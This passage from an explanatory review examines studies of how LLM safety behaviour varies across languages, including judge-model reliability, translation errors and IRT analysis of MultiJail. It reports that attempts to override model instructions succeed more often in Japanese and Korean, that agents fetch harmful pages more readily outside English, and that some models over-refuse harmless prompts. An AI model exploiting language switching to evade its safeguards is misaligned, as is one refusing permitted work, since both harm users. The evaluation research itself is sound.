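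Gaikwad's statistical test gives a probability of 0.0013 that chance alone would produce such a difference between English and the five other languages. This figure is somewhat too low, because the answers in those five languages all come from the same 75 requests and so are not independent.

Gaikwad also suggests that safety training since 2023 explains why 9.3% is so far below the 79% for GPT-4. This comparison is weak because the two tests used different models, requests and graders.

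### Twelve languages of South Asia

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is a much larger test of ten models, with 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Researchers who knew the region wrote the prompts in English, on subjects such as caste, religious hatred and traditional remedies for serious illnesses. Native speakers then translated them for meaning instead of word for word. Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28, or about 4%.

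GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. It labelled 18.7% unsafe, with rates for individual models ranging from 1.0% for xAI's Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, a small model from Alibaba. The 500 prompts included 125 harmless and 45 deliberately ambiguous ones, so these are not unsafe-response rates in the usual sense.

The paper's main finding is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the safety judgment changes in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This exaggerates the effect of switching from one language to another, because a single different label out of 12 is enough to break the agreement. If a model's answers get its usual label with probability q in each language, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 do is

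q¹².

For q = 0.85, this is only 14%, so a model could be fairly consistent from one language to the next and still rarely get 12 identical labels. The paper also reports a consistency score for each model, ranging from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3.

Errors by the judge reduce the agreement further. If GPT-4o mislabelled one answer in ten at random, 12 equally safe answers would all get the right label only 28% of the time. Bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of its labels, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa,

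κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.64, which is reasonable for such a task but leaves many errors. The labels also overlap. The guidelines define "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, yet "refusal" is a separate label. The judge could call a refusal "safe" in Hindi and "refusal" in Tamil, and this would count as a disagreement.

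The 200-token limit on answers may have made some languages look worse than others, because it allows fewer words in languages whose words split into more tokens. The guidelines allow the judge to label incomplete answers as ambiguous, so some answers labelled ambiguous may just have been cut off.

Even so, the pattern across languages is plausible. The models gave more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more ambiguous answers and refusals in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Over half of Qwen's answers in Odia were ambiguous, and Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. As in Somali, weaker models often gave confused answers or refused too often in less-resourced languages.

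One of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's examples does not support the conclusion they draw from it, that users can get around safeguards by switching languages. The prompt is a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. The judge labelled the models' answers "unsafe" in English and Hindi, but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi, which seems to mean that the answers were worse in English and Hindi.

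### A joint government test with human graders

The most careful check on judge models comes from a joint test by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results, but the tests date from February 2025 or earlier. They covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which appear in the results only as A and B.

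The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Some languages were tested on only part of it. The main measure was the share of acceptable answers, meaning answers that were relevant and did not help with harm. A judge model graded every answer. Human annotators then reviewed the answers, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

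On average, 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. These gaps are far smaller than the refusal gaps in Somali, probably because the models were larger and more proficient in most of the languages, and because the test counted harmless non-refusals as acceptable.

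Differences on individual tests were again larger than the average difference. French was only about one point away from English overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on prompts meant to override their instructions. Privacy results were weaker in English than in several other languages, one of a number of cases in which models are less safe in English.

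Attempts to override instructions produced the largest gaps between languages. In Japan's own run, they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. With 251 prompts in each language, chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attempt succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English, a split that chance would almost never produce.

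Missing safety training in Japanese and Korean is a more likely explanation for these gaps than a shortage of training text, since both languages have plenty of text on the web, but the test did not examine this explanation. Many of these prompts also depend on exact wording, which a translation can easily change.

In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category. At least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the attempts to override its instructions. The Kenyan team reported that models misread the prompt, repeated it, mixed Swahili with English, or gave part of a harmful answer before refusing. Poor comprehension and weak refusal training therefore both seem to contribute to these failures, but the report does not show how much each matters.

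The judge model and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The Japanese team published the details for 400 answers from each model:

| Japanese answers | Unacceptable, human count | Unacceptable, judge count | Refusals, human count | Refusals, judge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
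| First model | 81 | 41 | 152 | 67 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 224 | 150 |

The judge never marked an answer unacceptable when people accepted it, but it missed half or more of the answers that people rejected. Across languages, the answers it missed usually opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. A study that relied on this judge would have reported at most about half the true rate of unsafe answers in Japanese. Because the judge's accuracy varied by language, the study would also have misreported the differences between languages.

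The judge's errors on refusals had a different cause. In Farsi, it often missed a refusal that came after an explanation. The annotators noted that a blunt refusal sounds impolite in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, so models often decline indirectly. Differences in politeness can therefore account for part of a gap in refusal rates between languages. In Swahili, however, the judge counted more refusals than people did.

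Human labels have problems too. The Japanese team noted that the annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Most languages had few annotators. Vij and colleagues also used only one run per language for the main results.

The Cantonese results show how hard it is to keep a test the same across languages. One prompt was written as if T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* were under copyright, but the Canadian team graded the answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work expired in 2016, so the request was harmless there. The models also seldom replied fully in Cantonese. One model answered half of the prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" score mostly measures its answers in other languages.

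### Agents that fetch web pages

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to open a web page. If a harmful request includes the address of a page, the agent can decline to fetch the page, or it can read the page and then refuse to help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy measured these two decisions separately in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026). They used 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help with the task, and tested ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

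If c = 1 means that the model fetched the page and h = 1 means that its final answer was harmful, the two rates are

fetch rate = P(c = 1)

harm rate = P(h = 1 | c = 1).

The harm rate covers only requests for which the model fetched the page. If a model fetches the page for 40% of requests and gives a harmful answer to half of those requests, its harm rate is 50%, but only 20% of all requests lead to both a fetch and a harmful answer.

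In the main experiment, Nawal and colleagues translated the request and left the page in English. "Closed" models are those that their developers do not release for download. The four low-resource languages in the table are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. All figures are percentages.

| Models | Fetch rate, English | Fetch rate, Chinese and Hindi | Fetch rate, four low-resource languages | Harm rate, English | Harm rate, Chinese and Hindi | Harm rate, four low-resource languages |
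|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Two larger open models | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Four closed models | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

Averaged over all ten models, the fetch rate rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. Models might use tools more readily in other languages, so Nawal and colleagues also asked for harmless summaries of the same pages. The closed models fetched about 95% of the pages in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their fetch rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

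The closed models behaved similarly when the request included no address and they had to find a page themselves. They tried to fetch one for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

The language of the page mattered much less. When Nawal and colleagues translated only the page, the models still wrote most of their answers in English, and the average harm rate fell by 0.9 points for the small open models and 3.1 points for the closed ones. Telling the closed models to answer in the page's language raised their harm rate from 50.3% to 57.4% on matched requests. Nearly all of this increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where the rate rose by 12.3 points (95% interval 9.2 to 15.5). In Igbo and Swahili, it rose by 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.1), which is compatible with no change.

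The small open models' harm rate outside English falls once they have fetched a page, but this may be because they fail to understand the requests. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise each request's goal in English. The small models succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four low-resource languages. Another model sorted the small models' non-harmful answers by type. When the small models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of those answers were real refusals. In 79.2%, the model either blamed the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

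The fall in the harm rate came from requests that the small models did not understand. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the harm rate for these was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the low-resource languages. For requests the models understood, the rates were 67.9% and 71.0%, respectively. Closed models understood many more of the requests, and their harm rate rose outside English.

A small model can look safe in Igbo because it cannot write a useful answer, and a better model without matching safety training could be more dangerous. This is a good reason not to use small models as stand-ins for current ones. The four closed models in this study all date from 2025, so even their results do not show how the strongest current models behave. The answers were also sorted automatically, and nobody checked the sorting by hand.

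Nawal and colleagues also checked whether bad translations had caused the rise in fetching. OpenAI models had translated the requests, and two other OpenAI models judged whether each translation kept the original meaning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro applied a stricter test to the low-resource languages and accepted 91.2% of the Swahili translations but only 74.0% of the Igbo ones.

They then repeated the comparison with only the translations that all three judges had accepted. In Igbo, this left 202 of the 296 requests. The rise in the fetch rate across the ten models shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points (95% interval 20.2 to 26.3). In Swahili, the rise stayed at 18.9 points. Translations that the judges rejected therefore explain about four points of the rise in Igbo and almost none in Swahili.

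A second translation program gave a similar result for Igbo, where the closed models' increase fell from 34.2 to 29.7 points. But in Hindi the increase fell from 4.3 points to 1.0, so a small gap can depend heavily on the translator's choice of words.

These checks make it unlikely that gross translation errors caused most of the rise in Igbo or Swahili. But Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check the requests, and the models that judged the translations may be weak in Igbo. They also checked only for changes in meaning and intent, not whether a request sounds as threatening to an Igbo speaker as the original does to an English speaker.

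## Statistical studies of how much mistranslation explains

Nawal and colleagues estimated the effect of translation by discarding doubtful translations and repeating their comparison. This method gives one figure per language, but it doesn't show which requests the translators got wrong or what caused the rest of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out with a statistical model that gives each request a score in each language.

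Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions. They used the 315 MultiJail requests in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every request from each configuration, for a total of 1.9 million answers. They repeated the requests because a model may refuse on one run and answer on the next, which happened more often in low-resource languages.

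### A method from educational testing

A pupil's exam mark depends on the pupil's ability and on the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimates the two separately. Zhang and colleagues treated each model configuration as a pupil, each harmful request as a question and a safe answer as a correct one. Their equation for the probability of a safe answer is

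P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety.
- δ, an adjustment to θ for one model in one language. A negative value means that the model is less safe in that language than in English.
- β, the difficulty of the request in English. Nearly every model refuses a request with a very low β.
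- γ, the extra difficulty of a language, which applies to all requests and all models.
- τ, the prompt-specific gap: the extra difficulty of one request in one language after everything else.
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Examiners use a quantity like τ to find unfair questions. If a maths problem is about cricket scores, pupils who have never watched cricket may get it wrong more often than equally able pupils who have. Similarly, a high τ for a request in Bengali means that models fail on it more often than their general safety and their other Bengali results would predict.

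Suppose α = 1, θ = 1, δ = 0 and β = −1. In English, the part in square brackets is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2) = 0.88, and the model gives 12 unsafe answers in 100. In a language with γ = 0.3, the probability of a safe answer falls to σ(1.7) = 0.85. If this request also has τ = 1 in that language, the probability falls to σ(0.7) = 0.67, and the model gives 33 unsafe answers in 100.

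The same τ can have a much smaller effect on another request. With the study's average α of 2.72, the three probabilities would be 0.996, 0.990 and 0.870.

The equation alone can't determine τ, because adding 0.5 to every τ in Thai and subtracting 0.5 from the γ for Thai would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchors, which are requests they could assume were about equally hard in every language after accounting for γ. They left out requests that models almost always or almost never refused, compared English with every other language, and chose the 40 requests for which the models' behaviour changed least. They then held τ close to zero for these 40 in the statistical model.

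For the other 275 requests, they used a horseshoe prior. A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are likely. This one makes most values of τ very small but allows a few to be large, so a request gets a large τ only if the answers clearly support it.

They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data, where they knew which requests behaved differently in other languages. When half of the requests did, in a realistic mix of some becoming harder and others easier, 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, compared with 50% for a random choice. But when all the affected requests became harder, 60% were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random.

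If a translator softens most requests in a language, the softened requests look normal, and their effect goes mainly into γ. The prompt-specific gap therefore works well for finding a few bad translations among many good ones, but it would largely miss a translation that is slightly bad throughout. The equation also cannot fully separate a difficult language from models that are weak in it, because raising γ and every model's δ by the same amount does not change its result.

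### Translation quality and the prompt-specific gap

Zhang and colleagues scored every translation with four automatic measures of quality. Better translations had slightly lower τ, with an average correlation of about −0.10. Squaring this correlation gives the share of variance explained, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variance in τ. On XSafety, a test set that its makers translated with Google Translate, the correlation was only −0.02.

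Automatic scores are a rough guide to whether a translation is right. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated weakly with the automatic scores, averaging 0.09 for Chinese, 0.24 for Thai and 0.29 for Bengali. Scores this noisy would probably correlate weakly with τ even if translation quality mattered a lot. However, the native speakers' ratings correlated even more weakly with τ, at −0.01.

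A more important reason for the low figures is that really bad translations were rare. The native speakers gave 40 of the 945 translations one of the two lowest ratings and found noticeable problems in another 66. The mean τ was 0.582 for the 40 bad translations and 0.125 for those with the two highest ratings. If a fraction p of requests has a mean τ that is higher by d, that difference accounts for

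p(1 − p)d² / Var(τ)

of the variance. Here p is 0.042 and d is 0.457. If the variance of τ is about 1, which roughly fits the published averages, the result is 0.8%. A bad translation can therefore matter a good deal to one request and still explain almost none of the variation among hundreds.

The mean for the bad translations also depends on very few of them. Among the 50 highest values of τ in the three languages, six belonged to bad translations, where chance would put about two:

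| Subject of the English request | Language | Subject after translation | τ | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring a car | Bengali | Warming a car | 8.20 | 42.9% |
| Selling drugs to children | Bengali | Selling medicine to children | 5.19 | 69.6% |
| Hot-wiring a car | Chinese | Starting a car by connecting wires | 2.41 | 88.0% |
| Drugging someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly drinking it | 1.80 | 91.1% |
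| Drugging someone's drink | Bengali | Drinking it | 1.67 | 93.9% |
| A nuclear attack on a country | Bengali | Letting a country build nuclear weapons | 1.33 | 69.2% |

These six values add up to 20.6. The 40 bad translations had a mean of 0.582, which gives a total of 23.3, so the other 34 had a mean of only about 0.08, lower than the mean for the good translations. The table includes the six because their τ is high, so the rest were bound to have a lower mean. Even so, most bad translations evidently did little to make models less safe.

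The damaging errors involved particular words. English "drugs" can mean medicines or narcotics, and the Bengali translator used a word for medicine. The tests of word meaning cover this kind of polysemy, but here the translator made the mistake, so the models received the wrong word. The other errors involved slang or informal verbs with no obvious equivalent.

The table also shows why τ is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. The translations about the drink have a high τ, even though they no longer mentioned drugging and more than 90% of the answers counted as safe. Models presumably refused the English request almost every time, so even a small drop in the share of safe answers produces a high τ. In the Bengali car example, GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the answers as unsafe, but some of these may only have explained how to warm up a car. Other models may have guessed the original meaning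 and helped with that.

### A problem with English as the reference

Translation errors probably don't fully explain even the car example. The request had a τ above 5 in seven languages, and it seems unlikely that seven translators all made a serious mistake. τ was 7.92 for Thai, although the Thai speaker did not give that translation either of the two lowest ratings.

The English verb "hot-wire" may be the real cause. Its single word refers to a way of stealing a car, which probably makes the request very easy for a model to recognise and refuse. A language without such a verb needs a longer, more neutral phrase, so even an accurate translation may sound less criminal. Because β comes from English, a request that is unusually easy to refuse in English gets a high τ in every other language. This would be an ontology mismatch, which better translators could not entirely remove.

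Zhang and colleagues tested how much their results depend on using English as the reference language by refitting the statistical model with each of the nine other languages in that role. The lists of the 100 highest values of τ under different reference languages shared about 55 entries on average, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Many of the extreme cases are therefore robust, but nearly half of a typical list changes with the reference language.

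The car request also distorts a finding about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that high values of τ cluster in physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences. Among the 100 highest values, the 18 for theft have a mean of 4.02, the highest of any category. But eight of these are the same car request in different languages, and without them the mean falls to about 2.1, close to the mean for bullying (2.17). The mean for weapons, 2.70 over 16 entries, doesn't depend on the car request.

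Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between τ and the number of tokens in a translated request relative to its English version. Splitting words into many tokens may still make a whole language harder for a model, but that would raise γ.

They also tested whether τ helps the statistical model predict answers it was not fitted to. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the statistical model ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Including τ raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939 when they held back a random fifth of the data. When they held back a whole language, the AUC was 0.875 with or without τ. A developer could therefore use τ to find unusual requests in a language it has already tested, but not to predict problems in a new one.

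### Accurate translations with a high τ

Thirty of the high values of τ belonged to translations that native speakers had rated as perfect. Zhang and colleagues asked the speakers whether a cultural or conceptual difference might explain these values, and the speakers found at least one such difference in 12 of the 30 cases. Five of the 12 also had a framing shift, such as a less threatening tone.

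One example was a request in Bengali for an American politician's Social Security number. Many countries have no equivalent of that number, so Bengali text on the web may rarely treat it as sensitive. Another was a request in Thai for the home address of a partner at an American investment firm, whose name would mean little to most Thai readers. Other examples are less convincing, such as a request in Chinese for jokes about someone from Turkey, since Turkey is about as foreign to English speakers as to Chinese speakers.

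If all these cases come from the same 50 requests, serious mistranslation explains at most six of them and a cultural difference at most 12. The largest group, another 18, had a perfect translation and no cultural difference that the speaker could identify, so these have no explanation. The other 14 had translations of middling quality.

The evidence for cultural causes is also thin. Each language had only one native speaker, so nobody could check whether two speakers would agree. The speakers looked only at extreme cases. Because many requests in MultiJail mention American people or institutions, the speakers might have found cultural differences just as often in requests with a τ near zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore call culture a plausible contributing factor and do not claim that it explains τ in general.

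No native speaker rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, although the problem appeared to be largest in those languages. Of the 275 non-anchor requests, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English by more than the language's general effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

Some of MultiJail's requests are flawed in English too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as looking mostly or entirely harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that helps with such a request has done nothing wrong in any language. However, these ratings had no clear connection with τ.

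### Models that are less safe in English

The 22 configurations that failed most often in English were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so a better count is six of the 16 underlying models, from three companies. DeepSeek's model gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall.

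Grok showed the largest difference, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that answer without first reasoning in writing, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but these included eight versions of GPT and fewer versions of Grok. The reversal occurs on both test sets, although it affects different models.

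*How I Aligned Your Model* reports a similar result for an open model on another set of requests. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave unsafe responses to 11.9% of requests in English, compared with 5.0% in Amharic, 3.6% in Croatian and 1.7% in Czech. Its rate in Chinese (12.2%) was about the same as in English. Olmo, another open model, followed the usual pattern, with unsafe responses to 4.1% of requests in English and 17.6% in Albanian.

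Mistranslation could produce a reversal like Grok's if it made harmful requests so vague that even a willing model had little to help with. Zhang and colleagues argue against this because all the models received the same translations, but only some became safer outside English. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that already refuses nearly everything in English can hardly become safer than it is. Vague translations could therefore greatly reduce the share of requests answered by Grok, which answers a third of them in English, and hardly change Claude's.

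Failure to understand the requests seems to explain little of why Grok appeared safer in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for answers that showed a failure to understand the language, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the question. It found these in 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three languages. Removing them changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English was still 6 to 10 points higher than in the other three languages.

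This check rules out complete incomprehension as the main cause, but not subtler misunderstanding, because GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to accept any answer that engaged with the content. A model that misread one important word and gave a fluent, harmless answer would have passed.

### Doubts about the judge model

All these figures depend on GPT-5.2's grades. Its agreement with the two human graders was almost perfect in English, with an average kappa of 0.96, but lower in Javanese (0.74), Bengali (0.73) and Chinese (0.73). Each kappa comes from only 30 answers, so the differences between languages are uncertain. The human grades for six of the ten languages also relied on Google Translate, which could hide the errors of meaning the study was looking for.

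Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 9,450 answers. The three judges, including GPT-5.2, agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.75. Claude and Gemini both graded OpenAI's GPT-4o mini more strictly than GPT-5.2 did. The model's unsafe-response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% with Claude as the judge and from 6.5% to 7.8% with Gemini. Gemini gave slightly lower rates than GPT-5.2 for the versions of Grok and DeepSeek in the comparison. GPT-5.2 may be a little lenient towards OpenAI's models, but results for one of them are not enough to establish this.

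The judges disagreed on 17.7% of answers to the requests with the most extreme τ, compared with 9.8% for the rest, so the grades are least reliable for the requests that seem most interesting. Overall, disagreement correlated only weakly with the size of τ (0.10), so it can't explain most of the prompt-specific gaps.

### Seventy-nine languages and requests that were safe in English

MultiJail covers only ten languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure ignores requests that a model already answered unsafely in English:

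conditioned rate = P(unsafe in the other language | safe in English).

Two invented models show how this differs from the language gap. Each receives 100 harmful requests.

| | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the other language | Safe in English but unsafe in the other language | Language gap | Conditioned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 30 | 26 | 25 points | 26 / 95 = 27% |
| Model B | 40 | 45 | 12 | 5 points | 12 / 60 = 20% |

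Model B's language gap is small because its answers to 12 requests became unsafe while its answers to seven others became safe. The conditioned rate counts only the 12, so it is a better estimate of how often translation turns a refusal into an unsafe answer. If a model gives no unsafe answers in English, as in Gaikwad's experiment, the conditioned rate equals the ordinary unsafe-response rate.

In Migone's test, the mean conditioned rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Rates this high suggest that refusals in English are a poor guide to refusals in low-resource languages, but they do not directly measure the harm that language causes. Suppose a model answers any request unsafely 20% of the time, at random, in both English and another language. The language gap is zero, but the conditioned rate is 20%, because a fifth of the requests answered safely in English are answered unsafely in the other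 language. Repeating the English test and calculating the same rate between the two runs would show how much of the result is due to chance.

The conditioned rate also can't show a reversal. Grok's results improve in Bengali, but some requests it refuses in English would probably still succeed in Bengali, and the conditioned rate would count only those.

Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families and that most models shared this pattern. But translations in those languages were also more often degenerate, meaning the translation program had produced broken text, such as a phrase repeated over and over. It is therefore unclear from the study whether models are less safe in those languages or simply received worse text. Differences between models are easier to interpret because all ten received the same translations. These differences remained statistically significant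 after every control Migone applied, but they could still partly reflect how well each model handles broken text.

The ranking of the models was unstable. Migone calculated the conditioned rate in three ways that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same. Such rankings can shift partly because each model is safe in English on a different set of requests. A model that refuses only the most obviously harmful requests in English is judged on an easier set than one that refuses nearly everything. The results therefore support a general warning about low-resource languages better than a claim that one model is safer than another.

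Migone works for Welo Data, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells multilingual training data and evaluation services to AI developers. The company lists him as its vice-president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). In November 2025, it announced the results of a similar test, also with ten models and 79 languages (Welo Data, 2025), and the later paper seems to be based on the same work.

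Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) used English prompts from several existing sets, including MultiJail, and translated them with commercial software. People checked some of the translations, and an automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 answers, about 266 per model in each language. The company reported that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones, and suggested that a shortage of training data was the cause. Migone's later warning about degenerate translations weakens that explanation. Because the warning counts against the company's own earlier claim, it also makes the paper more credible than the company's marketing.

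### Errors in translated general tests

A single quality score for a whole translated request can be high even when one wrong word changes the request's meaning. Translation researchers often mark error spans instead, the exact words that a translator got wrong, and record the type and seriousness of each error. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to general tests of language models, where each question has a correct answer.

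There was a fair amount of agreement between the spans marked by language models and a specialised scoring program and those marked by human experts. A model may also fail a translated question because it doesn't know the answer or because the English question was already faulty. After both were accounted for, translation errors were still consistently associated with a drop in accuracy of some percentage points.

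This is better evidence of an effect than a simple correlation, because a model that answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in translation can't be failing for lack of knowledge alone. But the result doesn't carry over directly to safety tests. A translation error in a geography question nearly always makes the right answer less likely, while one in a harmful request may either make a refusal less likely, for example by turning "narcotics" into "medicine", or produce nonsense that no model could help with.

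### Translation errors that hide a gap

Bad translation can therefore make the language gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 5 of 100 requests in English and would give them to 20 in another language if the translations were perfect. The translator turns 30 requests into nonsense, including 6 of those 20, and the model's confused replies count as safe. The measured gap is then 9 points instead of 15. If the translator also makes 4 other requests harmless, and the judge wrongly marks the helpful answers as unsafe, the measured gap rises to 13 points, which is close to the true gap only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

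A model's poor comprehension of a language has the same effect as a nonsensical translation. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that the unsafe-response rate was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 points lower for Qwen3 32B, and attributes this to poor comprehension of Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%). Averaging the three models would make Yoruba look about as safe as English.

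*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave relevant answers in nearly all cases in high-resource languages but in only 80% in low-resource ones, so it measured harmfulness and relevance separately. *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that respond to speech, has a category for answers that are "safe by accident" because the model misunderstood the request. These made up 9.9% of the answers from GPT-realtime2, the safest model overall.

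Removing bad translations or bad answers helps, but it can also bias the results. *How I Aligned Your Model* excluded answers that had broken down into repetition. Apertus 70B's answers broke down this way on most of the Amharic requests, so its published rate for Amharic comes from the minority of requests it could handle, which are unlikely to be typical.

Some differences also remain after the worst translations are removed. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages, excluding requests that the translation program had left untranslated. One model refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but its over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. However, the judge worked from the English originals, so it would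 not have detected any translation that made a harmless request sound suspicious.

Mistranslation is a convincing explanation for a small number of extreme cases in MultiJail, and it may explain more in languages where translation programs often fail. It can't by itself explain why two models respond so differently to the same translated text, as GPT-4o mini and Llama did in Yoruba, or why so many well-translated requests have a high τ. But its effect could be larger than the 1% Zhang and colleagues estimated, since an error that affects a whole language would mostly not show up in τ, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

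Their results are also correlations. A direct test would be to correct the six bad translations and give the requests to the same models again, as the testers did in the crossword example. If models then failed on the corrected Bengali requests only as often as on other Bengali requests, the bad translations caused the extra failures. If models still failed far more often in Bengali than in English on a car request that a Bengali speaker had approved, the missing word for "hot-wire" would be a better explanation.

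## Experiments with literal and culturally adapted prompts

Even an accurate translation of a prompt can test the wrong thing. When testers translate an English request into Bengali, the people, places, agencies and laws in it usually stay American. Someone in Bangladesh who wanted to misuse another person's identity would ask about a local document, so a translated request for a politician's Social Security number doesn't show how a model would respond to them.

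Laws and insults cause similar problems. A joke about the head of state is legal in the United States, but insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a request that is harmless in the first country can get the user into serious trouble in the second. A translated insult may have no force in the new language, and the test omits the worst local insults because nobody would have thought of them in English.

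Cultural adaptation avoids this by rewriting the request with local people, places, laws and idioms. But it also changes the request slightly, so a different answer is harder to interpret.

### One request, translated and adapted

A harmless example shows the difference. The writer lives in California, where an office called the DMV registers cars.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | I'm registering my car at the DMV in Sacramento on 7/3. How can I kill two hours there for under $20? |
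| Literal German | Ich melde am 3. Juli mein Auto bei der DMV in Sacramento an. Wie kann ich dort für unter 20 Dollar zwei Stunden totschlagen? |
| Adapted German | Ich melde am 3. Juli mein Auto bei der Zulassungsstelle in Dortmund an. Wie kann ich dort für unter 20 Euro zwei Stunden totschlagen? |

The literal version is correct German, but hardly anyone in Germany would send it. The adapted version has a German office, city and currency. Both use *totschlagen* ("beat to death"), the usual German verb for killing time, so a model might wrongly refuse either one.

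If a model answered the literal version and refused the adapted one, the German setting would be the likely cause, because both versions are in German. If it answered in English and refused both German versions, the language would probably be the cause. However, Dortmund is not an exact counterpart of Sacramento, and replacing one institution with another could make a harmful request more or less serious without the testers noticing.

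A fourth version, in English but set in Dortmund, would show whether the German setting has the same effect in both languages.

### Language and setting in Korean

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used all four versions to compare English with Korean and an American setting with a South Korean one. The test has 1,235 harmful tasks on national security and public safety. Of these, 670 depend on particular people, places or institutions, and native Korean speakers prepared them in each combination of language and setting. The other 565 have no national setting, so they exist only in English and Korean. Every harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

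The 14 models fall into three groups:

- five closed models: GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro;
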